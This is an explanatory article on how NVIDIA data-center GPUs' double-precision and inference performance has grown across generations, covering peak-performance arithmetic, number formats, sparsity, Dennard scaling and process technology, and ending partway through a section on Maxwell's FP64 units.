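# How fast NVIDIA GPUs have improved: double-precision and deep-learning inference performance by generation

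## What GPU performance figures count and how growth is calculated

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. NVIDIA, an American company that now accounts for over 90% of data-center GPU sales, introduced its first GPU in 1999 to draw computer game graphics. Scientists later adopted GPUs for simulations, and in about 2012 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began using them for neural networks. GPUs have since become the standard hardware for AI, and many forecasts of AI development therefore take their speed into account.

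*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, a 2021 history by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally), its head of architecture research (Keckler) and a former chief scientist (Kirk), puts the growth of double-precision (FP64) performance at 35% a year from 2010 to 2020, and that of inference performance at more than 100% a year from 2012 to 2020. FP64 is the 64-bit arithmetic on which many scientific simulations rely, and inference means running a trained neural network to get outputs. Over ten years, growth of 35% a year multiplies performance by about 20, while growth of 100% a year multiplies it by 1,024. Dally and colleagues expected inference performance to keep growing at its recent pace for several generations and then slow to 35% a year. Anyone who projects AI progress from hardware has to decide whether and when that slowdown will happen, and the answer depends partly on what the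 performance figures count.

### How a GPU reaches its peak figure

An NVIDIA GPU consists mainly of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of circuitry that each have their own arithmetic units and a small, fast memory. The H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA (2022) introduced, has 132 SMs. Each SM has two kinds of arithmetic unit. One kind, CUDA cores, works on individual numbers. An SM applies one instruction to 32 sets of data at once, so it fetches and decodes the instruction once instead of 32 times.

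Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA first sold in 2017, multiply small matrices in a single instruction and so use far less energy handling instructions. They suit neural networks, which consist largely of matrix multiplications. The original version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one step counts as 128 operations.

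The numbers themselves sit mostly in memory chips next to the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips in the same package, and a 50 MB cache on the processor for data in frequent use. Many programs run only as fast as this memory can supply data, but peak performance, the figure at the top of most data sheets, leaves memory out. It is the product of three numbers:

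**peak performance = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate**

The H100 does 32-bit (FP32) arithmetic on its CUDA cores. It has 132 SMs with 128 cores each, or 16,896 cores in total. Each core can multiply two numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, which by convention counts as two operations. The clock runs at up to about 1.98 GHz, or 1.98 billion cycles per second, which gives 16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion = 66.9 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's data sheet rounds this to 67 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second).

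The clock rate is the least fixed of the three inputs. NVIDIA's H100 white paper gave a preliminary FP32 figure of 60 TFLOPS. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded*, the company then raised the clock from 1,775 MHz to at least 1,982 MHz, and the peak rose by 12% with no change in the number of cores. Data sheets also use the boost clock, the highest rate the chip can reach, rather than the lower base clock. For the V100 of 2017, *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) multiplies 5,120 cores by 2 and by a boost clock of 1.53 GHz to get 15.7 TFLOPS; the base clock of 1.3 GHz would give 13.3. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that under a heavy load the clock can move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second as the chip manages its power and temperature.

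The same formula applies to Tensor Cores, but the inputs differ. An H100 SM performs 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers with its Tensor Cores, compared with 256 on FP32 numbers with its CUDA cores. The Tensor Core clock is a little lower, at 1.83 GHz in the specifications that Glenn K. Lockwood has compiled. Multiplying 4,096 operations by 132 SMs and 1.83 GHz gives 989 TFLOPS, almost fifteen times the chip's FP32 figure.

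### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the significant digits. As Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, the exponent bits set the range, or how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits set the precision. Two formats of the same length can divide their bits differently. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has the range of FP32 and fewer significant digits than FP16. FP8 comes in two versions that divide their eight bits differently.

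| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Decimal digits (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 16 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 7 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 3 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | under 1 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | under 1 |

FP4 is usable only because small groups of numbers share a scale factor, which restores some of the range. Integer formats such as INT8 (whole numbers from −128 to 127) also need scaling. GPU speed in these formats is measured in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) because the operations are not floating-point.

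Short number formats can lose small changes to large numbers. In FP16, representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A simulation of the weather or an aircraft wing may add small changes to large quantities at every time step. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the errors can accumulate until the final result is useless.

Neural networks tolerate low precision better. Each value in a network comes from a sum of many products, in which small rounding errors partly cancel, and the final output often depends only on which of several candidates scores highest. Tensor Cores can also multiply FP16 numbers and add the products in FP32, which reduces rounding error in the sum. Low precision can also speed up some work that needs FP64 accuracy. Dongarra and colleagues report a solver for large systems of equations that does most of its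 work in FP16 and then corrects the answer in FP64. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, it ran 4.4 times as fast as a solver that used FP64 throughout.

Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, and halving their length usually doubles the Tensor Core peak, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The inference trend of Dally and colleagues starts with FP32 in 2012 and ends with INT8 in 2020, so part of the gain comes from easier arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats because shorter formats can do less and can't be halved indefinitely. For a user who only wants a network's answers, the gain is still real as long as the answers stay as good. A mixed series is therefore suitable for that user, but measuring how much better the hardware has become at a given operation requires a fixed format.

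### Peak, measured, dense and sparse figures

Measured throughput is the work a chip or system does on a real model, for example in images or tokens (pieces of words) per second. It can fall far below the peak. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, reviewed a group of the company's computing clusters and found that training jobs averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they consider healthy. A figure was available for only about a fifth of the workloads.

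Some of the loss comes from the dimensions of the matrices. Software cuts matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills any gaps with zeros, which the Tensor Cores process unnecessarily. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, this added 2–3% to the operations on average for large, well-aligned matrices, but could add more than 50% for small ones. Measurements can also be wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of peak while counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations that the model required. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peak figures to compare GPUs across almost two decades because these figures avoid such problems and exist for chips of every age. No single AI benchmark covers that period.

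A peak figure may be dense or sparse. Since the A100 of 2020, Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros if two of every four neighboring weights in a network are zero, a pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity. This halves the multiplications, so NVIDIA lists a sparse figure twice the dense one. A network needs an extra round of training to fit the pattern, and without it gets no speedup from sparsity. Dally and colleagues state that a network trained this way loses no accuracy on a wide range of tasks.

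NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for FP16 Tensor Cores, with an asterisk marking it as the sparse figure. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) halves this to the dense figure, 989, before comparing the chip with others, as NVIDIA's competitor AMD does on its own comparison page. Even specialists mix sparse and dense figures. Dally and colleagues' table comparing the V100 with the A100 shows a fivefold rise in FP16 performance, from 125 TFLOPS (dense) to 624 (sparse). A footnote gives the A100's dense figure as 312 TFLOPS, which is two and a half times the V100's.

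### Per die, per watt and per dollar

A die is a single piece of silicon, and until recently a flagship GPU usually had only one. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of 2024 joined two large dies in a package that software treats as one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues also count the package as one GPU, which is reasonable for a buyer but means that the measured improvement includes the gain from doubling the silicon. NVIDIA has been inconsistent about whether its product names count dies or packages. In 2025 the company said it would name its next server rack NVL144 after the number of dies, although, as Glenn K. Lockwood notes, the rack would still hold 72 GPUs. By January 2026 the name was NVL72, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

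Growth figures also change when performance is divided by power or price. The usual measure of power is thermal design power (TDP), the sustained wattage that a chip's cooling has to handle. Between the A100 and the H100, dense FP16 performance rose 3.2 times while TDP went from 400 to 700 watts, so performance per watt rose only 1.8 times. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a data center with a fixed electricity supply. Dividing by price has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, which covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or about 32% a year.

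### Growth rates and doubling times

If performance rises from P₁ to P₂ over n years, the annual growth rate g and the doubling time T are:

**g = (P₂ / P₁)^(1/n) − 1**

**T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)**

The twentyfold rise in FP64 performance over ten years is equivalent to annual growth of 20^(1/10) − 1, or 35%, with a doubling time of 2.3 years. The dates affect the result, since the same rise over nine years would be 39% a year. Mixing dense and sparse figures distorts the rate much more. Over the three years from the V100 to the A100, FP16 performance grew 36% a year if both figures are dense, but 71% if the V100 figure is dense and the A100 figure is sparse.

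New GPUs arrive about every two years, and some bring much larger gains than others, so the calculated growth rate depends on the start and end years. Suppose a company releases chips of 10, 40, 50 and 200 TFLOPS in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. Performance grows 65% a year from 2010 to 2016, but 50% a year from 2010 to 2014. Growth is 12% a year from 2012 to 2014 and 100% a year from 2014 to 2016, so an analyst who looked only at 2012 to 2014 might wrongly conclude that progress was ending.

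Fitting a line through all the points reduces this problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues use least squares to fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of each chip's performance over time. If the slope is β, annual growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For the invented chips, this gives growth of 58% a year. The result still depends on which chips the analyst includes, and a single rate can hide a change of pace during the period.

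### Generations of data-center GPUs

The table below lists the main generations, the date each was first released, and a flagship GPU for each. It leaves out Turing (2018) and Ada Lovelace (2022), which were designed mainly for desktops and workstations. Process names such as "7 nm" once referred to a physical length on the chip but are now only labels for a manufacturing technology.

Die size has barely changed since 2017. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) gives 815 mm² for the V100, and NVIDIA gives 826 mm² for the A100 and 814 mm² for the H100. All three are close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Much of Blackwell's jump in transistors therefore comes from its second die. Rubin, which NVIDIA planned to release in the second half of 2026, also has two large compute dies, and it moves the circuits for external connections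 to separate small chips, according to SemiAnalysis.

The power figures for the newest chips are less certain than the rest. Del Sozzo and colleagues inferred the B300's figure from the specifications of a multi-GPU server platform, and Rubin's range comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weaker source than NVIDIA's own documents.

| Generation | Year | Flagship | Process | Large dies | Transistors (billions) | TDP (watts) |
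|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 2010 | C2050 | 40 nm | 1 | 3 | 238 |
| Kepler | 2012 | K20X | 28 nm | 1 | 7.1 | 235 |
| Maxwell | 2014 | M40 | 28 nm | 1 | 8 | 250 |
| Pascal | 2016 | P100 | 16 nm | 1 | 15.3 | 300 |
| Volta | 2017 | V100 | 12 nm | 1 | 21.1 | 300 |
| Ampere | 2020 | A100 | 7 nm | 1 | 54.2 | 400 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100 | 4N | 1 | 80 | 700 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | B200 | 4NP | 2 | 208 | 1,000 |
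| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | B300 | 4NP | 2 | 208 | about 1,100 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Rubin | 3 nm | 2 | 336 | about 1,800–2,300 |

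## Dennard scaling, its end around 2005, and the turn to parallel chips

Between 2010 and 2024, the number of transistors in NVIDIA's flagship data-center GPU rose about 70-fold, and its power limit rose about fourfold. Power would have risen less under Dennard scaling, the pattern that held until about 2005. Each generation of transistors was smaller and faster than the last, and used so much less energy that a chip of a given size could run on the same power as before. Dennard scaling ended when chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

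Moore's law is about how many transistors fit on a chip, while Dennard scaling is about how fast they run and how much power they use. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. Transistor counts have still kept rising in the twenty years since Dennard scaling ended, because chipmakers have improved cooling, held down clock rates and left parts of the chip idle.

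### Dennard's rules

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one electrode, the gate, lets current flow through a channel in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink this switch without changing how it behaves. Their method was to divide every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, k, and to multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same. The other quantities follow:

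| Quantity | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k |
| Current | 1/k |
| Capacitance | 1/k |
| Delay | 1/k |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² |
| Area per circuit | 1/k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 |

Capacitance is the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. It is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it scales by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k. Delay is the time it takes the current to deliver the charge, or capacitance × voltage ÷ current, so it also scales by 1/k. Power is voltage × current, so it scales by 1/k². The area of the circuit scales by 1/k² too, so power per unit of area does not change.

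For a whole chip, engineers usually write the power used in switching as:

**dynamic power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges its capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Multiplying that energy by switches per second gives power. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) applies this formula to one square millimeter of chip. When the circuits' dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, the area holds k² times as many circuits, each with 1/k of the capacitance, k times the frequency and 1/k² of the squared voltage. Power per square millimeter therefore stays the same, since k² × 1/k × k × 1/k² = 1.

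The formula describes CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power mainly when its output changes. Chipmakers adopted CMOS in the 1980s to replace nMOS circuits, which drew power continuously. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one.

The industry followed Dennard's rules only loosely. CMOS saved so much power that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would work in existing systems. They then lowered it roughly in line with transistor size until the 130 nm process. Even so, the power density of microprocessors rose thirtyfold, mainly because designers roughly doubled the clock rate in each generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4. They did this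 partly by splitting the work into smaller steps. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that a clock cycle lasted 60–90 times as long as the delay of a simple logic gate in the late 1980s, but only 12–25 times as long in 2003–2004.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but it never turns off completely. The electrons in the silicon have a range of thermal energies, and a few have enough to get through even below the threshold. This leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, at which leakage was negligible. At 400 millivolts it would be about 10,000 times as large. The range of electron energies depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't narrow it. Horowitz and colleagues point out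 that Dennard noted this limit in his original paper.

By the 90 nm process, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, and designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage. This also limited how far they could lower the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts reduces the gap from 0.7 to 0.4 volts, and the transistor slows considerably.

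Designers now choose the supply and threshold voltages together. A lower threshold allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saves switching energy but increases leakage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, so some of the leakage in a modern chip is intentional. Cooling a chip well below room temperature would also reduce leakage, but the National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually costs more than it saves. The 2005 date is approximate, because the supply voltage began to level off at the 130 nm process, and one generation earlier in high-performance processors.

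### One shrink, with and without a lower voltage

A full process generation has typically meant k = 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. The table shows the effect of one such shrink on a chip of constant size, assuming the smaller transistors can switch 1.4 times as fast in every case.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, power capped |
|---|---|---|---|
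| Transistors | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Voltage² | 0.51× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock rate | 1.4× | 1.4× | 0.71× |
| Chip power | 1× | 2× | 1× |
| Operations per second | 2.7× | 2.7× | 1.4× |

If the voltage falls, the chip has twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast, for 2.7 times the operations per second at the same power. If the voltage is fixed, that performance takes twice the power. To stay within the old power limit, the designer can either slow the clock to 0.71 of the older chip's rate or keep the faster clock and use half the area. Either way, performance rises to only 1.4 times that of the older chip.

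The results agree because, at constant power, performance depends only on the energy per operation. With each new process, this energy falls by a factor of k³, or 2.7, if voltage also falls, and by a factor of k, or 1.4, if voltage stays fixed. If a new process arrives every two years, performance grows 66% a year in the first case and 18% a year in the second.

Real designs fall in between. Doubling the number of active circuits at the same clock rate and power requires each circuit to use half the energy. Lower capacitance reduces the energy by a factor of 1.4, and lowering the voltage by 15–20% can provide the rest of the reduction. The lower voltage makes each circuit slower than it could have been, so the chip gains performance only if the program can use the additional circuits.

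### Computations per joule

Measurements of computers' energy efficiency show a slowdown at about the same time. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, reported in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger, one of Horowitz's co-authors in 2005, found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. Annual growth had fallen from 56% to 31%, which reduces the improvement over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

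The later rate of 31% a year is still well above the 18% in the fixed-voltage example. Small voltage cuts explain part of the difference, and better designs explain more. The 31% rate is an average over many kinds of computer, and some products have improved much faster. AMD reported that the efficiency of its mobile processors rose by a factor of 31.7 between 2014 and 2020, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the company's data and attributed the result to improved design and optimization.

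### What smaller transistors still provide

Dally (2019) told a conference of chip designers in *The Future of Computing* that process technology was no longer helping and that Moore's law was dead. Two years later, he and his colleagues were more moderate. They expected each smaller process to fit more transistors on a die and to reduce the transistors' capacitance, and therefore the energy each operation needs.

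Figures from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, support the later view. The table gives TSMC's comparison of each process with the one before, from its technology overview and, for 5 nm, from its *Logic*. A chip designer can take the power saving or the speed gain, but not both in full.

| Process | Compared with | Logic density | Power at same speed | Speed at same power |
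|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (N7) | 16 nm | 3× | up to 55% lower | up to 30% higher |
| 5 nm (N5) | 7 nm | 1.84× | 30% lower | 15% higher |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 5 nm | 1.6× | over 30% lower | 20% higher |
| 2 nm (N2P) | 3 nm (N3E) | 1.2× | 36% lower | 18% higher |

The 5 nm process fits the fixed-voltage calculation well. A density gain of 1.84 times corresponds to k = 1.36, which would reduce energy by 26% at fixed voltage and by 60% under Dennard's rules. TSMC reports a 30% reduction. At 2 nm, density rises only 1.2 times, which would save about 9% at fixed voltage, yet power falls by 36%. Most of this saving must come from changes other than size. The main one is the nanosheet, a new transistor shape whose gate surrounds the channel and can shut off current more effectively.

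TSMC scheduled mass production at 5 nm for 2020 and began it at 2 nm in 2025. According to TSMC, the basic 2 nm version uses 30% less power than the 3 nm process. Two successive savings of 30%, from 5 nm to 3 nm and from 3 nm to 2 nm, halve the energy per operation, so efficiency improved by about 15% a year over five years. The savings are TSMC's own figures, and a finished GPU may gain less because it also uses energy for memory and for moving data. Even if the figures are accurate, 15% a year is less than half of the 35% a year by which FP64 performance grew, and it explains only a small part of the growth in inference performance.

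Moore's law has slowed as well. From the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, the number of transistors per die rose about fivefold while die area stayed similar, a doubling every three years.

Density gains are also uneven. On-chip memory (SRAM), which GPUs use for caches and registers, has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022), discussing 3 nm results that TSMC presented at an industry conference that year, described SRAM scaling as having collapsed while logic kept close to its historical trend. One SRAM cell occupied 0.021 square micrometers at both 5 nm and 3 nm. Reports on 2 nm conflict. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, published before TSMC's presentation, gave a smaller cell area of 0.0175 square micrometers. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* drew on a later, more detailed presentation and gave the old figure of 0.021. It reported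 that memory density rose about 10%, with TSMC reducing the circuitry around the cells.

Memory shrinks less than logic, so it takes up a growing share of each new chip unless designers include less of it. This is one reason chip density increases less than logic density. For its 2 nm process, TSMC lists a gain of 1.2 times in logic density but only 1.15 times in chip density.

The cost per transistor has flattened too, since each new process makes a wafer more expensive. When a new process doubled the number of transistors on a wafer, its price could rise by half and each transistor would still be 25% cheaper. With a density gain of only 15%, any wafer price increase above 15% makes transistors more expensive.

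### Why a power limit favors many slow units

At a fixed power, a chip can do more operations per second only if each one takes less energy. Making a single processor faster usually increases the energy per operation, because a higher clock rate needs a higher voltage, and energy rises with the square of the voltage.

If an arithmetic unit needs 1.0 volt at full speed but only 0.7 volts at half speed, two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed but use 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49 of the power. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that for an inverter, the simplest logic gate, on a 90 nm process, a small increase in speed required about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

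Running a single sequence of instructions quickly also takes many transistors, because the processor needs complex circuitry to predict which instructions will come next, reorder them and find ones it can carry out at the same time. Under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb used by engineers at Intel, doubling the transistors in a processor made it only about 50% faster. Using the same transistors for a second processor can double performance if there is enough work for both.

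Intel's processors show how much energy this took. After adjusting for improvements in process technology, the National Research Council reports that the Pentium 4 of 2000 was about 6 times as fast as the i486 of 1989 but used 23 times the power, or about 4 times the energy per instruction. On the same process, 23 processors like the i486 would therefore use as much power as one Pentium 4 and do almost four times as much work. According to Dally's 2019 talk, a complex ARM processor core used about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an instruction, while adding two 16-bit numbers took only 0.032 picojoules, so nearly all of the energy went to handling the instruction.

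This approach has limits. Many programs have steps that depend on earlier results, and additional processors sit idle while they wait for those results. The National Research Council estimated that simpler processors could reduce energy per instruction by at most a factor of about ten, because simplifying them further would reduce performance faster than energy. More units also take up more silicon, and each doubling of their number saves less energy than the last, so a manufacturer may prefer a smaller, cheaper chip with fewer units running at a slightly higher voltage.

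The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that power would limit even parallel processors within a decade, and recommended more research on chips specialized for particular tasks. It put the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, but NVIDIA's C2050, an air-cooled card, had a power limit of 238 watts in 2010. The power limit for GPUs was therefore less rigid than the report implied, and NVIDIA has raised it several times since.

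### GPUs from 2006 to 2010

A chip can calculate the colors of most pixels independently, so graphics runs well on many slow processing units. NVIDIA's GPUs were therefore parallel before Dennard scaling ended. The GeForce 6, released in 2004, had a peak of 108 billion FP32 operations per second (108 GFLOPS), compared with 8 GFLOPS for a conventional processor of the time. Few scientists could use that speed, because they had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing triangles.

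NVIDIA removed this obstacle in November 2006 with the G80 GPU and CUDA, a programming language for it that resembled the widely used language C. The G80 was the first NVIDIA GPU with streaming multiprocessors, which could run ordinary calculations separately from the graphics circuitry. Existing scientific software did not benefit automatically, because most of it ran as a single sequence of steps, often in the older language Fortran. David Kirk, then NVIDIA's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois developed a course to teach parallel programming, and NVIDIA funded centers at many universities.

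The G80 had 681 million transistors and a peak of 346 GFLOPS in FP32, from 128 cores each doing two operations per cycle at 1.35 GHz. The H100's FP32 peak is about 190 times as high. It has 132 times as many cores, but its clock is only 1.47 times as fast, so almost all of the improvement over the 16 years between the two chips came from parallelism.

The G80 could not do FP64 arithmetic in hardware, since computer games did not need it. NVIDIA first added FP64 in 2008 with the GT200, which had one FP64 unit in each multiprocessor and an FP64 peak of about 78 GFLOPS. The Fermi generation of 2010 raised FP64 to half the FP32 rate on its data-center cards. Dally and colleagues give Fermi's FP64 peak as 750 GFLOPS, although NVIDIA listed the C2050 at 515. Fermi also added error correction for its main memory, which matters because a single flipped bit can spoil a simulation that runs for days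 on thousands of GPUs.

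## Double-precision performance from 2010 to 2020

A year after Fermi's release, NVIDIA researchers considered in *GPUs and the Future of Parallel Computing* (Keckler, Dally and colleagues, 2011) how GPUs could keep improving now that new manufacturing processes no longer brought large voltage cuts. Ten years later, Dally and colleagues reported that FP64 performance had risen 20-fold from Fermi to Ampere, or 35% a year, as the 2011 article had "largely predicted".

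Published specifications support the 35% figure for ordinary FP64 arithmetic, and almost all of the gain came from adding arithmetic units. Growth averaged 47% a year up to 2017, then slowed to 8% a year from 2017 to 2020. The later figure would be higher if it included the FP64 Tensor Cores that NVIDIA introduced in the A100.

### The energy argument of 2011

In 2011, supercomputer designers were aiming for an exascale machine, one that could do 10¹⁸ FP64 operations per second, on 20 megawatts. That allowed 20 picojoules (pJ) per operation for memory and networking as well as arithmetic. *Homework Slides* (VanOrden, 2013), a student's summary of the 2011 article, gives the starting points as about 225 pJ for a GPU and 1,700 pJ for a conventional processor.

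Smaller transistors could provide only part of the saving. In a keynote that year, Keckler (2011) estimated that an FP64 multiply-add took 50 pJ on a 40 nm process and would take 7.6 pJ at 10 nm. This follows because switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Shrinking a circuit's dimensions by a factor of four cuts its capacitance by four, and lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.7 volts cuts the energy by a further factor of (0.9/0.7)² = 1.65, for a total reduction by a factor of 6.6.

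A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the arithmetic took 25 pJ per operation, about a ninth of the GPU's total. Most of the rest went to handling instructions and moving data. Sending 256 bits across 10 mm of chip took 310 pJ, and one access to main memory took about 10,000 pJ. New manufacturing processes also reduce the energy used by wires less than the energy used by arithmetic. Keckler expected the 310 pJ to fall only to 174 pJ at 10 nm, so data movement would take a growing share of the energy unless designers reduced it.

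One proposal was to give each thread (one of the many parallel streams of work on a GPU) a tiny cache of four to six values. About 40% of the values programs produced were read only once, within three instructions, so keeping them close to the arithmetic units could avoid up to 80% of accesses to an SM's main register file. That file used about 15% of the SM's power, so the cache could save at most about 12% of that power. No single change of this kind would have been enough. Keckler estimated that better architecture and circuits, slower clocks and lower voltages could together improve efficiency 20 to 40 times, in addition to the gain from the manufacturing process, but would require about three times the chip area.

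### The chip projected for 2017

The researchers applied these ideas to Echelon, an NVIDIA research project on exascale computing. In a talk, Keckler (2011) described a 10 nm chip for 2017 with a peak of 16 TFLOPS in FP64. A cabinet of 128 such chips would use 38 kilowatts, or about 300 watts per chip, including its memory and share of the network. The table compares the design with the GPUs NVIDIA sold. The number of Echelon units is calculated from the 16 TFLOPS peak and the talk's clock targets of 2 to 2.5 GHz.

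| | Echelon (projected for 2017) | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 10 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 290 | 815 | 826 |
| FP64 multiply-add units | 3,200–4,000 | 2,560 | 3,456 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2–2.5 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| FP64 peak (TFLOPS) | 16 | 7.8 | 9.7, or 19.5 with Tensor Cores |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Power (watts) | about 300 | 300 | 400 |

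The V100 had half the projected performance on a die almost three times as large. Going from the 515 GFLOPS of Fermi's C2050 to 16 TFLOPS in seven years would have required growth of 63% a year, but NVIDIA achieved 47%. Echelon was a research design for scientific computing, so its specifications were more a target than a product forecast. Even so, if this chip was the prediction, "largely predicted" overstates its accuracy.

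Slower growth in transistor density explains much of the gap. Shrinking every length fourfold, from 40 nm to 10 nm, would fit 16 times as many transistors into the same area. The V100 was only about 4.6 times as dense as the C2050, and the A100 11.6 times. NVIDIA's products also had to serve AI customers, who had little use for FP64. The forecast was more accurate in predicting that gains would come from thousands of arithmetic units, with only a modest increase in clock rate.

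### FP64 peaks by generation

The table lists each GPU's peak FP64 performance without Tensor Cores. A unit here means the hardware that performs one FP64 multiply-add per clock cycle. The last column shows how much of each chip NVIDIA devoted to FP64.

| GPU | Year | FP64 units | Clock (GHz) | FP64 peak (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | FP64 units per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
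| C2050 (Fermi) | 2010 | 224 | 1.15 | 0.515 | 144 | 75 |
| K20X (Kepler) | 2012 | 896 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 250 | 126 |
| K40 (Kepler) | 2013 | 960 | 0.745 | 1.43 | 288 | 135 |
| M40 (Maxwell) | 2015 | 96 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 288 | 12 |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 1,792 | 1.48 | 5.3 | 732 | 117 |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 2,560 | 1.53 | 7.8 | 900 | 121 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 3,456 | 1.41 | 9.7 | 2,000 | 64 |

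Kepler used many slow units to save power. Compared with the C2050, the K20X had four times as many FP64 units, ran them at 64% of the clock speed, and delivered 2.5 times the performance at almost the same power limit. HPCwire (2012) reported that NVIDIA had earlier promised only "over 1 teraflop" of FP64 in its paper on the chip.

The next large gain came with Pascal. The P100 was made on a 16 nm process with a new kind of transistor, the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around three sides of the channel and controls the current better. It had twice as many units as the K20X and ran them at twice the clock rate, for four times the performance. The clock rate therefore changed much more during the decade than a comparison of 2010 with 2020 suggests.

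The P100's FP64 speedup over the K40 depends on which K40 clock rate is used. The K40's peak was 1.43 TFLOPS at its base clock and 1.68 TFLOPS at its highest boost clock, which makes the P100 3.7 or 3.2 times as fast, respectively. NVIDIA described the P100 as three times as fast. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* put the ratio at more than three, which is correct at either clock rate.

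### Why Maxwell had almost no FP64

The M40 had less than half the C2050's FP64 performance, although it came out five years later. Fermi did FP64 arithmetic at half its FP32 rate and Kepler at a third, but Maxwell at only one thirty-second. Maxwell kept only a few FP64 units, so FP64 programs could still run, but slowly.

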